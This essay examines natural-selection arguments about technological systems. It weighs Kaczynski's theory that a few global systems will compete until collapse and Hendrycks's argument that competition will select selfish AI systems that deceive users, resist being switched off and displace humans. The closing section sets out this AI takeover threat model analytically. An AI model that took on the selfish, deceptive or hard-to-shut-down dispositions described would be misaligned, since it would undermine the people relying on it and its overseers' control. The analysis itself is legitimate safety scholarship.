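# Would self-propagating technological systems outcompete humans? Natural-selection arguments and the problem of small numbers

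## What natural selection needs in order to work

Natural selection is the process by which variants that survive and reproduce better than their rivals come to make up more of a population. Charles Darwin set it out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to explain how living things change. Later writers applied it to languages, inventions, companies and states, and recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them conclude that if technological systems that spread themselves compete, the systems left will be those best at surviving and spreading, and that these may have no use for people.

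This literature contains two separate claims. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that spread to the detriment of humans. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician then serving life in prison for a mail-bombing campaign against industrial society, argued in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) that a handful of world-spanning systems would fight for power until everything collapsed. In the book *Anti-Tech Revolution* he added that selection among so few competitors works too poorly to produce restraint. One can accept either claim and reject the other, but there is some tension between them because Hendrycks's argument requires strong selection, while Kaczynski's requires selection to be weak, at least at producing restraint.

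Kaczynski called the competitors self-propagating systems, meaning systems that tend to promote their own survival and spread, either by growing or by producing new systems that share some of their traits. Examples include organisms, wolf packs, nations, corporations and political parties. A group can be self-propagating even if its members don't intend to spread it, just as bees don't intend to propagate their hive.

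The worry that machines will displace humans is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, predicted in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, that machines would succeed humans as masters of the earth. Butler thought that usefulness to people played the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals, and that machines would depend on people to reproduce until they had reproductive organs of their own. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* follows the idea through a paper of about 1867 by the future economist Alfred Marshall, on a machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself, to Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and an essay by George Eliot (1879). The current dispute is largely about timing. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that they and their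 critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but disagree about how near it is. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt the equations of evolutionary biology to AI systems that design their successors.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Modern versions of the argument usually start from a short list by the American evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970) he reduced Darwin's reasoning to three conditions:

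- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Differential fitness: the differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter for success.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold. Evolution doesn't require genes, because inheritance through culture would also work, and it doesn't require scarcity. Suppose two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster than the other. Daughter cells inherit their strain's rate of division, so the faster strain makes up a growing share of the population even though neither takes food from the other and the slower strain keeps multiplying. A group can therefore lose ground under selection without dying out, and anyone who argues that selection favours machines over people has to show which of these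 outcomes they mean.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example from outside biology. Browsers differed in speed, security and features, and each new version kept most of the previous one. Users downloaded the browsers that worked better, so Chrome spread while Internet Explorer lost users until Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's traits have also spread to its chief rival's browser.

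Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that Lewontin's 1970 list is too strict, because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. It is enough for a trait linked to fitness to be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have.

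The conditions can also hold without producing any change, as Godfrey-Smith explains in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Take two large and two small individuals. Suppose the large ones leave three offspring, one of which happens to be small, and the small ones leave a single small one. Large individuals have reproduced better, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and yet the new generation again has two of each. The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolution, shows where the advantage went. It splits the change in the average value of a trait z into two parts:

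Δz̄ = Cov(z, w) + E_w(Δz)

Here w is an individual's number of descendants divided by the population average. The covariance term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The inheritance term measures the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, taken over all offspring. If we score large as 2 and small as 1, the covariance term is +0.25 and the inheritance term is −0.25, so they cancel. If engineers correct each new AI model for the faults of the last, their corrections would count in the inheritance term and could offset selection in the same way.

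### Fitness, drift and the unit of selection

Fitness is a variant's expected success, relative to its rivals, in surviving and leaving descendants or copies. An organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, whichever happens. A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme repeatedly copied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original strands grows about 1,450-fold in 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage.

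Biologists express such differences as a selection coefficient, s, the proportional advantage or disadvantage of a variant. A variant with s = 0.01 leaves 101 descendants for every 100 that its rival leaves. Lewontin mentions a variety of maize pollen that fertilises only 62% as many ovules as the normal kind, which makes s = −0.38. The simplest model of selection turns these numbers into a forecast. If variant A makes up a fraction p of the population, and A and B leave on average W_A and W_B offspring each, then A's share in the next generation is

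p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B)

A small advantage is enough for a variant to take over a population if selection runs for enough generations. A variant that starts at 1% of the population needs about 920 generations to reach 99% if its advantage is 1%, and fewer than 100 if its advantage is 10%.

The forecast assumes exact copying and a population so large that chance effects average out. Real populations also undergo drift, which is change in their make-up through chance. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family, the population changes even though the twins' traits did not differ. The smaller the population, the stronger the drift. In the equation above, only the better variant can reach fixation, the point at which one variant has replaced all the others, but in a small population a worse variant sometimes does. Kaczynski's claim about small numbers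 depends on this.

Natural selection needs a population of things that vary, compete and pass on their traits. The kind of thing that does this is called the unit of selection, and it need not be the organism. A trait that succeeds at one level can be ruinous at another, as in Lewontin's example of house mice. Certain gene variants spread because they get into more than their fair share of successful sperm. Selection among mice works against these variants, because mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile. If every animal in a small population comes to carry two copies of a sterility variant, the population dies out.

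Godfrey-Smith's chapter recounts a general warning that the biologist George Williams drew from conflicts of this sort. Even if restraint benefits a group, a selfish mutant inside it can still flourish at the other members' expense, and competition within groups usually outweighs any advantage one group has over another. So "selection will favour restraint" has no definite meaning until its author names the unit of selection.

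Identifying what is evolving can take some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, the things that evolution copies, and interactors, the things whose interactions with the environment determine which copies multiply. In human evolution, genes are replicators and people are interactors. Godfrey-Smith once found the distinction helpful but now rejects it, because he thinks anything that meets Lewontin's conditions can evolve without two kinds of entity. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole trained language model as the organism and its training run as growth within one life, even though training may look like trial and error.

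### Why "what survives, survives" is not enough

Kaczynski's principle of selection is roughly that the systems with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread better than others. He calls this "an obvious tautology", which is nearly right. It would be true even of pebbles on a beach, where hard ones outlast soft ones.

Kaczynski next proposes that, in any sufficiently rich environment, selection will produce systems with increasingly complex and sophisticated means of surviving and propagating themselves. Unlike the tautology, this is a claim about the world that could be false. He says that he cannot prove it, but offers it as plausible and consistent with how organisms and organisations behave. The tautology does not support it, because sorting things by durability does not by itself make anything more sophisticated.

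*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* describes a case of pure culling, in which disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith counts this as only a part of natural selection. Usage is not settled, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to defend a wider definition. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes a similar point to Godfrey-Smith's about whole planets. If there are many separate biospheres and some happen to have properties that help them last, then after a long time most of those remaining will have such properties because the others are gone, even though nothing in the process gives any biosphere a tendency to acquire them.

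Selection can build complex new traits, rather than only filter existing ones, when it is repeated with reproduction between rounds. Godfrey-Smith uses the eye as an example. Suppose that a genetic background, X, contains everything needed for an eye except one last mutation. While X is rare, that mutation is very unlikely to occur in one of its carriers. If X is useful for some other reason, selection multiplies its carriers, and each one is another independent chance for the mutation to occur. If the mutation occurs in one carrier in a million per generation, it would take 100,000 generations on average to appear among ten carriers, but only about one generation among a million. Each completed step then becomes the common background for the next. Mutation would have almost no chance of assembling an eye without selection, which can only preserve what mutation has already produced.

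The effect depends on the absolute number of carriers, not just their share of the population, since ten carriers in a population of ten still provide only ten chances for the next change. It also matters only for traits that take many steps. If a single change could produce the trait from any starting point, selection would not make the trait more likely to appear. Ancient writers such as Empedocles and Lucretius imagined a burst of variety at the beginning of the world, after which the malformed creatures died out. Their accounts could not explain traits that take many steps because they included only one round of variation and selection.

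A catastrophe that eliminates the most reckless states is a single round of selection. For selection to build a sophisticated capacity for restraint, the surviving states would have to multiply, vary and go through selection again many times. States might learn restraint by other means, such as reasoning about what happened to their neighbours.

### Paradigm and marginal cases

Lewontin's conditions are a pass-or-fail test that a great many things pass. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith replaced this test with a set of scales. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, the kind that can evolve new and useful structures. Others only minimally meet Lewontin's conditions, or are marginal cases that merely resemble Darwinian populations. Three of the scales matter most, and reviews of the book by Burian (2010), Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues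 (2011) and O'Connor (2012) describe what happens at the low end of each.

Copying fidelity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When it is too low, mistakes destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call error catastrophe. Perfect fidelity also stops evolution, because it leaves no variation to select. Either problem could arise in software. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which small language models reproduced with heritable variation. Over longer lineages, content under selection adapted and neutral content drifted, much as theory predicts. But a lineage that learned to copy itself perfectly would no longer evolve, and the one real language model tested, among the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the experimenters' computing budget. The paper concludes that large, capable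 models are not on a path to this kind of evolution.

Another scale is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary terrain in which each location is a possible design and the height of the ground is that design's fitness. When the terrain is smooth, a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can climb step by step. A population on jagged terrain gets stuck on a low peak because every small step from there leads down.

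The remaining scale measures how much an individual's success depends on its own features. When success depends mostly on circumstance, the result is drift. The cells of the human body show how a population can lose its Darwinian character this way. Only eggs and sperm contribute to the next human generation, so a liver cell's position in the body prevents it from having descendants there, however much it divides. Godfrey-Smith calls the process that led to this de-Darwinizing. Cancer occurs when cells start competing again.

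His longer list includes the amount of variation and the degree to which one individual's reproductive success reduces another's. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that this reproductive competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. The two strains in surplus broth meet Lewontin's conditions but are not a paradigm case by that standard.

O'Connor doubts that anyone could measure these properties. A landscape that is moderately smooth all over could have the same average smoothness as one that is half flat and half jagged, although populations would evolve very differently on them. Coarser labels such as "high" and "low" do not solve this problem. Godfrey-Smith answers that the scales are a heuristic, and O'Connor accepts them as a big-picture framework. That view seems right for technological systems too. Nobody can give the world's companies a meaningful smoothness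 score, but knowing which property a population lacks is still useful.

Quite a few of the systems in dispute lack a feature important to natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases because they replicate without mutating. They also treat empires and human societies as marginal because these grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Kaczynski's definition ignores the difference between growth and reproduction, counting both as propagation. An empire that doubles its territory has propagated itself in his sense, but there is still only one empire, not a population of slightly different ones for selection to act on.

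## Kaczynski's argument that a few global systems will compete until they destroy themselves

Kaczynski built a theory of collapse on this broad notion of propagation. He murdered three people and injured 23 with bombs aimed mainly at scientists, and died in prison in June 2023, according to DW's *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski dies in prison aged 81* (2023). His crimes are not evidence about how competition works, so the theory can be judged on its merits.

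Kaczynski set out the theory in his 2011 essay and expanded it into Chapter Two of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which came out in 2016 and in a revised edition in 2020. He opens the chapter by admitting that his argument is speculative and that rational people may disagree with it. He also distances himself from Social Darwinism, the doctrine that the winners in a competition are better people than the losers, and says he means only to describe which systems win.

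### The seven propositions

Kaczynski numbers his main claims from 1 to 7. He says he can't prove any of them, but he supports some with reasoning and others mostly with examples. He calls a functioning component of a larger system a subsystem, and the larger system its supersystem. For example, a family is a subsystem of a band of hunter-gatherers, and the band is a subsystem of a tribe.

Proposition 1 is that selection in a rich environment produces ever more sophisticated systems. In the book, Kaczynski added the human eye and immune system as examples and argued that selection can produce equally complex developments in human groups. This is only an analogy, since he doesn't show that nations or companies have gone through anything like the many rounds of selection that produced the eye.

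Kaczynski argues for Proposition 2, which is that selection in the short term favours systems that pursue immediate gains and largely ignore later consequences. He points out that the systems best suited to five years of competition may not be those that would last best over thirty or two hundred years without competitors. He imagines a forested region divided among small rival kingdoms. The kingdoms that clear the most land grow more crops and feed more people, which gives them a military advantage. Any kingdom that spares its trees for the future falls behind, and stronger neighbours eliminate it. Reckless kingdoms come to dominate the region, the forests disappear, and all the kingdoms collapse in the ecological disaster that follows.

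This could happen, but it depends on whether the reckless kingdoms take nearly all the land before the damage to it causes a disaster. Suppose reckless and careful kingdoms start with half the land each, and the reckless kingdoms' holdings grow 2% a year faster. After 50 years, the careful kingdoms still hold 27% of the land. If the difference is 10% a year, they hold less than 1%. If disaster struck in year 50, there would still be plenty of careful kingdoms in the first case but almost none in the second. The outcome also depends on whether the damage spreads. If it stays on the land that the reckless kingdoms cleared, the careful ones take over the region.

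Kaczynski thinks that something similar, though more complicated, probably happened to the ancient Maya, but says that clean historical examples are hard to find. In 2011 he added an invented case in which one savings bank bets heavily on property during a boom, so it can pay more interest than a cautious rival. It takes most of the rival's depositors, then goes broke when prices fall. By the time of the book he had a real case, the American lenders who made risky housing loans before the crash of 2008. He concludes that competition seems to have forced many of them into risks that later ruined them, although he supposes rather than shows that smaller lenders could not have survived by staying out. He notes that the government rescued the two largest, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The case is decent evidence that competition rewards recklessness, but it differs from the case of the kingdoms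 because the larger system absorbed the lenders' failures, while nobody could rescue the kingdoms.

The proposition applies to fewer kinds of foresight than its wording suggests. Kaczynski uses "foresight" to mean giving up something now in order to survive later, and his reasoning works when the sacrifice comes early and the benefit comes only after rivals have had time to win. A kingdom that stores grain against next year's drought also looks ahead, but it may be stronger than its neighbours within a year, in which case selection would not remove that kind of foresight.

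Kaczynski's argument does not require anyone to think about the future. Animals that kept their gills while moving onto land would have been ready for a return to the water, but gills took energy to maintain and were useless on land, so the animals that lost them did better. This is why whales, which descend from land animals, drown if they stay under too long.

Proposition 3, which Kaczynski presents as a corollary of Proposition 2, is that subsystems tend to become dependent on their supersystem and on the particular conditions inside it. While the supersystem is stable, subsystems that prepare for its collapse waste resources that their rivals put to use. For example, domestic sheep would not last long without people to protect them from predators, and trade unions could not survive the end of industrial society. Kaczynski allows for exceptions where the supersystem is loose, since in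 some environments a family of hunter-gatherers could live without its band. His reasoning also suggests that the proposition fits best where disaster follows a long period of stability, because a supersystem that suffers a crisis every few years would favour subsystems that keep reserves.

The remaining four propositions concern size. Proposition 4 is that transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate. Kaczynski argues briefly that a system can't organise its own survival unless its parts can quickly inform and help one another. Proposition 5 is that this is the only consistent limit on the reach of human groups, and that selection tends to produce some groups that come close to it. He introduces it with the words "Human experience suggests". In an appendix he mentions the Persian Royal Road, which carried letters by relay over 1,600 miles, and the relays of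 runners on the Inca roads. The Aztecs had no adequate roads for their runners, and their empire was loosely held together and often in revolt. These cases show that large empires need fast messages, but they are weaker evidence that nothing else consistently limits an empire's size, and Kaczynski concedes in a note that bureaucratic organisation mattered too.

In Proposition 6, Kaczynski argues that because messages now cross the world almost instantly, natural selection tends to produce some groups that operate globally, and that it would continue to produce such systems if machines replaced people. He calls them global self-propagating systems and cites superpowers, multinational companies, religions and criminal networks as confirmation.

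Proposition 7 is that power will mostly end up with a relatively small number of global systems. Kaczynski again says that human experience suggests this, but he also gives an argument that does not depend on human nature. He argues that selection favours the most powerful global systems, which eliminate or subjugate the weaker ones. If many small systems formed a coalition strong enough to resist, the coalition would itself be a global system. This last point is true by definition, so it cannot show that there will be few global systems. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the strong absorb the weak faster than new rivals appear, for which he offers no figures.

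### From competition to collapse

Kaczynski says "intuition tells us" that a few extremely powerful systems competing for short-term power will tear the world apart. None of his propositions mentions this collapse, but he tries to make the intuition more precise. He argues that for hundreds of millions of years, conditions on Earth have stayed within limits that let complex life evolve. By Proposition 3, everything alive today depends on those limits, and large organisations also depend on newer conditions, such as stable economic relationships. He expects several reckless systems using modern technology to push conditions far outside the old limits, and finds it extremely difficult to imagine otherwise. He adds that breakdowns spread quickly in a closely connected world, and that self-destruction would explain why astronomers hear nothing from other civilisations.

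Kaczynski's confidence varies with the outcome. In 2011 he called it nearly certain that global disaster would come sooner or later. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* he treats two outcomes of unchecked technological development as nearly certain: the devastation of the biosphere and the end of the technological system. He describes the idea that it would also leave the planet without complex life as a plausible hypothesis and his own opinion.

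Even the more precise version leaves out how narrow the limits are on the conditions that systems depend on, and how far competition would move those conditions before the competitors noticed. Proposition 2 also explains slow dangers much better than fast ones. Competition can favour a country that burns coal, because the country gains now and suffers decades later. But a country that starts a nuclear war it cannot survive loses within days, so selection for short-term advantage works against it. Kaczynski treats the failure to ban nuclear weapons and the failure to limit carbon emissions as the same kind of recklessness. His reasoning explains the failure to limit emissions quite well. To explain the failure to ban nuclear weapons, he would need to show how competition leads countries into wars that none of them can win, for example by rewarding those that take a small risk of war each year.

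### Why a single power or a treaty would not bring stability

An obvious objection is that the competition might stop, either because one system defeats all the others or because the few that remain agree to refrain from dangerous forms of competition. Kaczynski answers that such agreements are easy to talk about but hard to conclude and enforce, and he cites the continued existence of war and nuclear weapons as evidence. He admits one success, the international phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which he attributes to their minor economic importance and the availability of substitutes. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that whether a treaty can work depends on its economic cost, which cheaper substitutes can lower.

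He then supposes that world peace has arrived anyway, under one victor or a binding agreement, and gives three reasons why it would not last:

- The world would still be highly complex and closely connected, so a local breakdown could spread everywhere. Engineers deal with this in a factory by building barriers between its parts. Doing the same for the world would require a plan to regulate its economic and political development in detail, and Kaczynski argues in the book's first chapter that nobody could carry out such a plan.
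- The victors would lose the common enemy that held them together. A system becomes global partly because its strongest subsystems set aside their quarrels to face outsiders. Once the outsiders are gone, Proposition 2 applies to the subsystems, and they compete without restraint.
- New competitors would keep appearing. By Proposition 1 they would evolve ways of escaping notice or suppression until some were strong enough to challenge the dominant systems. Kaczynski thinks that this is already happening, and lists drug cartels, hackers, young companies, and armies that come to control the governments they serve.

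The first of these does not depend on selection and would apply even in a world without competition. For the second, Kaczynski quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that a party breaks into divisions once it has gained its point, and gives four historical cases. Romans themselves blamed the disintegration of their republic on the easing of outside pressure after about 130 BC. Mexican factions turned on one another after defeating a Spanish landing in about 1829. The American states put up tariffs against one another after the war with Britain ended in 1783, and British and American commanders quarrelled bitterly in 1944 once Germany was losing. All four cases support the claim that victory weakens alliances. But Britain and the United States remained allies, and the American states adopted a stronger federal government within a few years, which shows that people who fall out after a victory can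 also build new institutions to manage their disputes.

The third reason depends on the word "rich" in Proposition 1, which Kaczynski never defines. The word matters in his discussion of Tikopia, a Pacific island of 1.8 square miles. The philosopher David Skrbina had suggested to him that a small isolated island might serve as a model of the whole Earth. Tikopia's settlers devastated it ecologically during their first 800 years. They then changed how they produced food, and their descendants lived there for about 2,000 more years without economic collapse, although whole clans died in at least two wars. Kaczynski replies that an island of about 1,300 people with bows and arrows was too simple, and not rich enough, for strong new competitors to keep arising, and that with advanced weapons or mining the islanders would have ruined it. He is probably right about the weapons. But the islanders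 made the kind of adjustment he thinks global systems will fail to make, and he doesn't specify how rich a society must be before such an adjustment becomes impossible.

### The mammal's body and the small-numbers passage

The argument so far has a gap, because Proposition 2 is only about the short term. If selection goes on long enough, one might expect more prudent systems to replace the ones that ruin themselves. Kaczynski considers this possibility through the objection that the world might be as well organised as a mammal. A mammal's body consists of millions of cells, each a self-propagating system, yet they don't compete destructively unless the animal gets cancer, and they need no outside threat to keep them cooperating.

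He answers that selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce that cooperation. A line of descent that reaches generation N has survived tests of every length up to N − 1 generations. With one generation a year, a line a million generations long has passed tests lasting one year, ten years, a thousand years and nearly a million. Many millions of such tests left only animals whose bodies serve survival over short, medium and long periods. The mechanisms that stop cells from fighting one another evolved through this selection.

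Kaczynski says that two things change once systems become global. The first is that there are far fewer candidates for selection. He writes that a mammal species has had millions of individuals in each generation for almost all of its history, even if it once fell to a few thousand, whereas plausible contenders for world dominance will probably number in the dozens, or possibly the hundreds. With so few, he thinks it safe to say that selection will be "inefficient" at making the dominant global systems fit to survive. He adds that species with a few large animals are more vulnerable to extinction than those with many small ones, but grants that the analogy is far from perfect.

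The second change is that the failure of a single system can disrupt the whole world. When a small, isolated system breaks down, the damage is local, and selection continues among the systems elsewhere. But after relatively few failures of global systems, the world will probably be so badly disrupted that no large or complex system survives. Trial and error would then end before it had time to produce global systems with anything like a mammal's internal peace.

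Either of these arguments can hold without the other. Selection could be inefficient among thirty systems even if every failure were harmless, and a single catastrophe could cut it short even if it were efficient among thousands. For the first argument, the passage gives the number of competitors, but how well selection works also depends on how much they differ. The second depends on the chance that a given failure is fatal to everyone, which the passage leaves out. The chance of getting through 50 failures is about 0.5% if one in ten is fatal to everyone, and about 95% if one in a thousand is.

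Kaczynski's own examples include a failure that was not fatal. In an appendix, he describes how the communist countries fell behind the West and remade their governments and economies in imitation of it, while the Soviet Union broke apart. The Soviet Union was one of two superpowers, yet the world's other systems kept operating after it collapsed. One case can't establish how likely such a failure is to be fatal, but it shows that a failure on this scale can leave survivors who learn from it.

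The same appendix contains his only evidence that numbers matter among human organisations. He treats it as well known that government agencies are less efficient than private companies. He attributes this to selection, which acts strongly on the thousands of companies that constantly form, merge and go bankrupt, but weakly on the roughly two hundred sovereign states, which seldom appear or disappear. But he also says that governments rarely let a failing agency close. An organisation that is never eliminated escapes selection however many others there are, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of number. Even if agencies are generally less efficient, slow turnover and government rescue could explain it.

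Kaczynski's answer also changes the comparison. The objection was that the world might resemble a mammal, with global systems as its cells. He instead treats each global system as a whole mammal and asks whether selection among them could make each one peaceful inside. That bears on whether a superpower will hold together, but not on whether superpowers will refrain from fighting one another. A mammal's cells cooperate because bodies with conflict among their cells lost out to other bodies. There is only one world, so no such selection among worlds can occur, however many global systems there are. Any restraint between global systems would have to come from something other than the process that made mammals.

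Kaczynski answers that nobody can design a peaceful world. In 2011 he argued that such a world would be extremely complex and that people cannot predict how complex systems behave over the long term. His case against a planned peace depends on the limits of prediction, not on evolutionary theory.

The small-numbers passage is also in some tension with the earlier propositions, which require selection among large systems to be strong enough to eliminate those that show restraint. Kaczynski could reply that this is easier than producing an elaborate capacity for restraint, because a single conquest can remove a careful kingdom, while building that capacity takes many rounds of improvement. He could also say that global systems acquired their recklessness earlier, when their ancestors were small and numerous. Both replies have some force, but chance has more influence over the outcome when competitors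 are few, so a cautious power might win through lucky geography or allies.

### What happens to people who are no longer useful

The book adds an argument about people that the 2011 essay lacks. Kaczynski directs it at technologists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expect machines to let them live for centuries. For this argument, he explicitly sets aside his prediction of collapse and assumes that the technological system survives.

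Kaczynski argues that, in the long run, self-propagating systems will take care of people only as far as doing so benefits the systems. People would have to benefit the systems more, relative to what they require, than any non-human substitute. He thinks they will not, because people need food, housing, education, medical care and a lot of sleep, while machines can work almost continuously. Machines would only need to make better technical decisions than people about how the dominant systems survive and spread, since art, conversation and tact would have no use in a world without people.

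Governments and companies support many people who are of no use to them, including the very old, the severely disabled and prisoners serving life sentences. Kaczynski says they do this because they still need everyone else. The useful majority feels compassion, and would bitterly resent a system that discarded people when they grew old, since its own members expect to grow old too. Once all people are useless, he argues, there will be no useful majority to placate, and selection will favour systems that eliminate people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. He thinks merging with machines would only delay this. A human part of a hybrid would last only until an artificial part did the job more cheaply, and the system would meanwhile remove love, compassion and other feelings that got in the way. He expects the same for human minds copied into computers.

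In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, the economist Robin Hanson calls the prediction of collapse poorly argued but credits Kaczynski with seeing that futurists too easily assume a competitive world will still need them. That seems right, because competition does not guarantee people a place, and anyone who expects one should be able to say what will secure it.

Kaczynski's stronger claim, that selection will eliminate people, is less well supported. As evidence, he cites cuts to pensions and other benefits in the United States and several European countries, mostly from press reports in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments short of money would have made such cuts whether or not machines were replacing workers. He himself expects the trend to fluctuate, and cites a September 2016 news report that American household incomes had made their first big gain since 2007.

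How strongly selection would act depends on how much supporting people slows a system's growth. A state without people would double its size relative to one that supports them in about 70 years if it grew 1% a year faster, and in about four years if it grew 20% faster. The burden of supporting people could shrink as a share of output if machines made a society much richer, or grow if people occupied land and used energy that machines could use. Kaczynski doesn't estimate this burden, but elsewhere in the chapter he predicts that the technological system will expand until it uses every available resource, including the sunlight that wild plants live on. If he is right, people would have trouble surviving even if the systems ignored them.

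Kaczynski's small-numbers claim also creates a difficulty for his argument that competition would eliminate people. If selection among dozens or hundreds of global systems is too inefficient to produce restraint, it is not obvious why it would be efficient enough to remove every system that spends something on people. Companies are numerous and compete hard on costs, but they already drop workers they do not need, and those workers survive because families and states support them. By Kaczynski's count there are only about two hundred states, which limits selection among them. Selection is therefore strongest among the organisations that support the fewest people whose work is not needed. Something else would have to eliminate people, perhaps a deliberate decision by whoever or whatever controlled the states. Whether people could prevent such a decision depends on how much of their present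 power comes from their work and how much from votes, property and control of armed force. Kaczynski considers only their work and their capacity to rebel.

### Moen's philosophical criticism

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) objects mainly to values that Kaczynski relies on but never states. Kaczynski counts the harms of technology but leaves out its benefits, such as a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He assumes that people in pre-industrial societies could accept disease stoically, but does not assume that people today could accept the troubles of modern life in the same way. Moen concludes that Kaczynski condemns industrial society more because of these unstated values than because of the facts.

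This is a good objection to that verdict, but it has less bearing on whether global systems will destroy themselves, because a prediction can be correct regardless of its author's values. Moen even accepts one of the premises, that technological progress is an arms race in which groups that hold back lose ground.

Two of Kaczynski's other points affect the prediction. He allows for only two futures with advanced technology, the eradication of humanity or a life like that of domestic animals, and gives no argument for ruling out others. He also insists that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable time, which is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of how all of them will end. He could answer that we can expect a badly built bridge to fall without knowing when or where it will crack. But that answer works only if the general tendency is well established, and he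 relies on intuition for the decisive step from competition to collapse.

### The chain of premises

The claim about useless people is a side branch, since it assumes that the collapse does not happen. The argument for collapse needs all of the following:

1. Natural selection acts on states, companies and other organisations, and would act on machines that replaced them. Kaczynski takes this from his definition of a self-propagating system.
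2. Systems that give up short-term advantage for the sake of the long term lose to those that don't. He argues for this with the forest kingdoms.
3. Fast transport and communication will leave most power with a few dozen, or possibly a few hundred, global systems. He relies on human experience and a short argument about power.
4. Selection among so few systems is too inefficient to make them fit for long-term survival. He considers this safe to say, and compares states with companies.
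5. The failure of one global system can wreck the rest, so trial and error will end early. He infers this from how closely connected the world is, without estimating the risk.
6. Neither planning, nor a treaty, nor a single world power can supply the restraint that selection fails to produce. He argues for this at length, partly from the claim that people cannot control how societies develop.
7. Unrestrained competition will push conditions on Earth beyond what any complex system can survive. He rests this on intuition and on what he finds difficult to imagine.

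## The argument that selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

Kaczynski applied the theory of selection to superpowers and multinational companies, which are few and change slowly. Hendrycks applies it to AI systems, which could be numerous and change within minutes. He expects the winners to displace people, whereas Kaczynski expected them to destroy themselves.

His argument has two main premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. With the supporting steps filled in, it runs as follows:

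1. AI systems differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between armies pushes people to adopt whichever systems perform best and to supervise them less. People's wishes about safety therefore lose influence over which systems spread.
3. Selection usually favours behaviour that spreads an individual's own information over behaviour that helps others at its own expense.
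4. The conditions that let animals evolve to help one another would not hold between AI systems and people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish towards people.

Hendrycks contrasts this with an invented story about a company called OpenMind, which discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to deter rivals. Its researchers are trustworthy, so nearly all advanced AI turns out well. He thinks this outcome is highly improbable because he expects there to be many developers. If some build unselfish systems, he argues, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

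### How strong selection would be

The first premise is easy to meet. Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention" and requires only that new systems resemble old ones. A developer who trains a model from scratch still meets this condition by reusing an earlier model's design, data or training environment. He expects fitness to differ because people will keep systems that are useful, that only appear useful, or that are awkward to switch off because daily operations depend on them.

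Hendrycks concludes that evolution by natural selection is assured and that only its intensity is in question. But a great many things meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving anything new, so most of the argument depends on the intensity. His case for strong selection assumes the following:

- Number: there will be many AI agents at once. He gives no figure, but reasons that many useful systems already exist, that progress will be gradual, and that several systems can work in parallel.
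- Variety: the agents will differ because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different needs, and because a varied population is less likely to share one fatal weakness.
- Speed: several generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.
- Competition: economic and military rivalry will be intense, and no worldwide agreement will suspend it.

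Hendrycks cites a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher that links the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation, but only heritable variation in fitness counts. If a million assistants differ in tone of voice but are equally ready to deceive their users, selection among them cannot make deception more or less common.

The takeover time depends heavily on the assumed speed of each generation. A variant with a 1% advantage needs 920 generations to take over a population. That would be a little over nine hours at a hundred generations an hour, but 460 years if a generation is a new commercial release every six months. Strong selection can make up for slow generations. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rival needs only 13 generations, or less than seven years at the slower pace.

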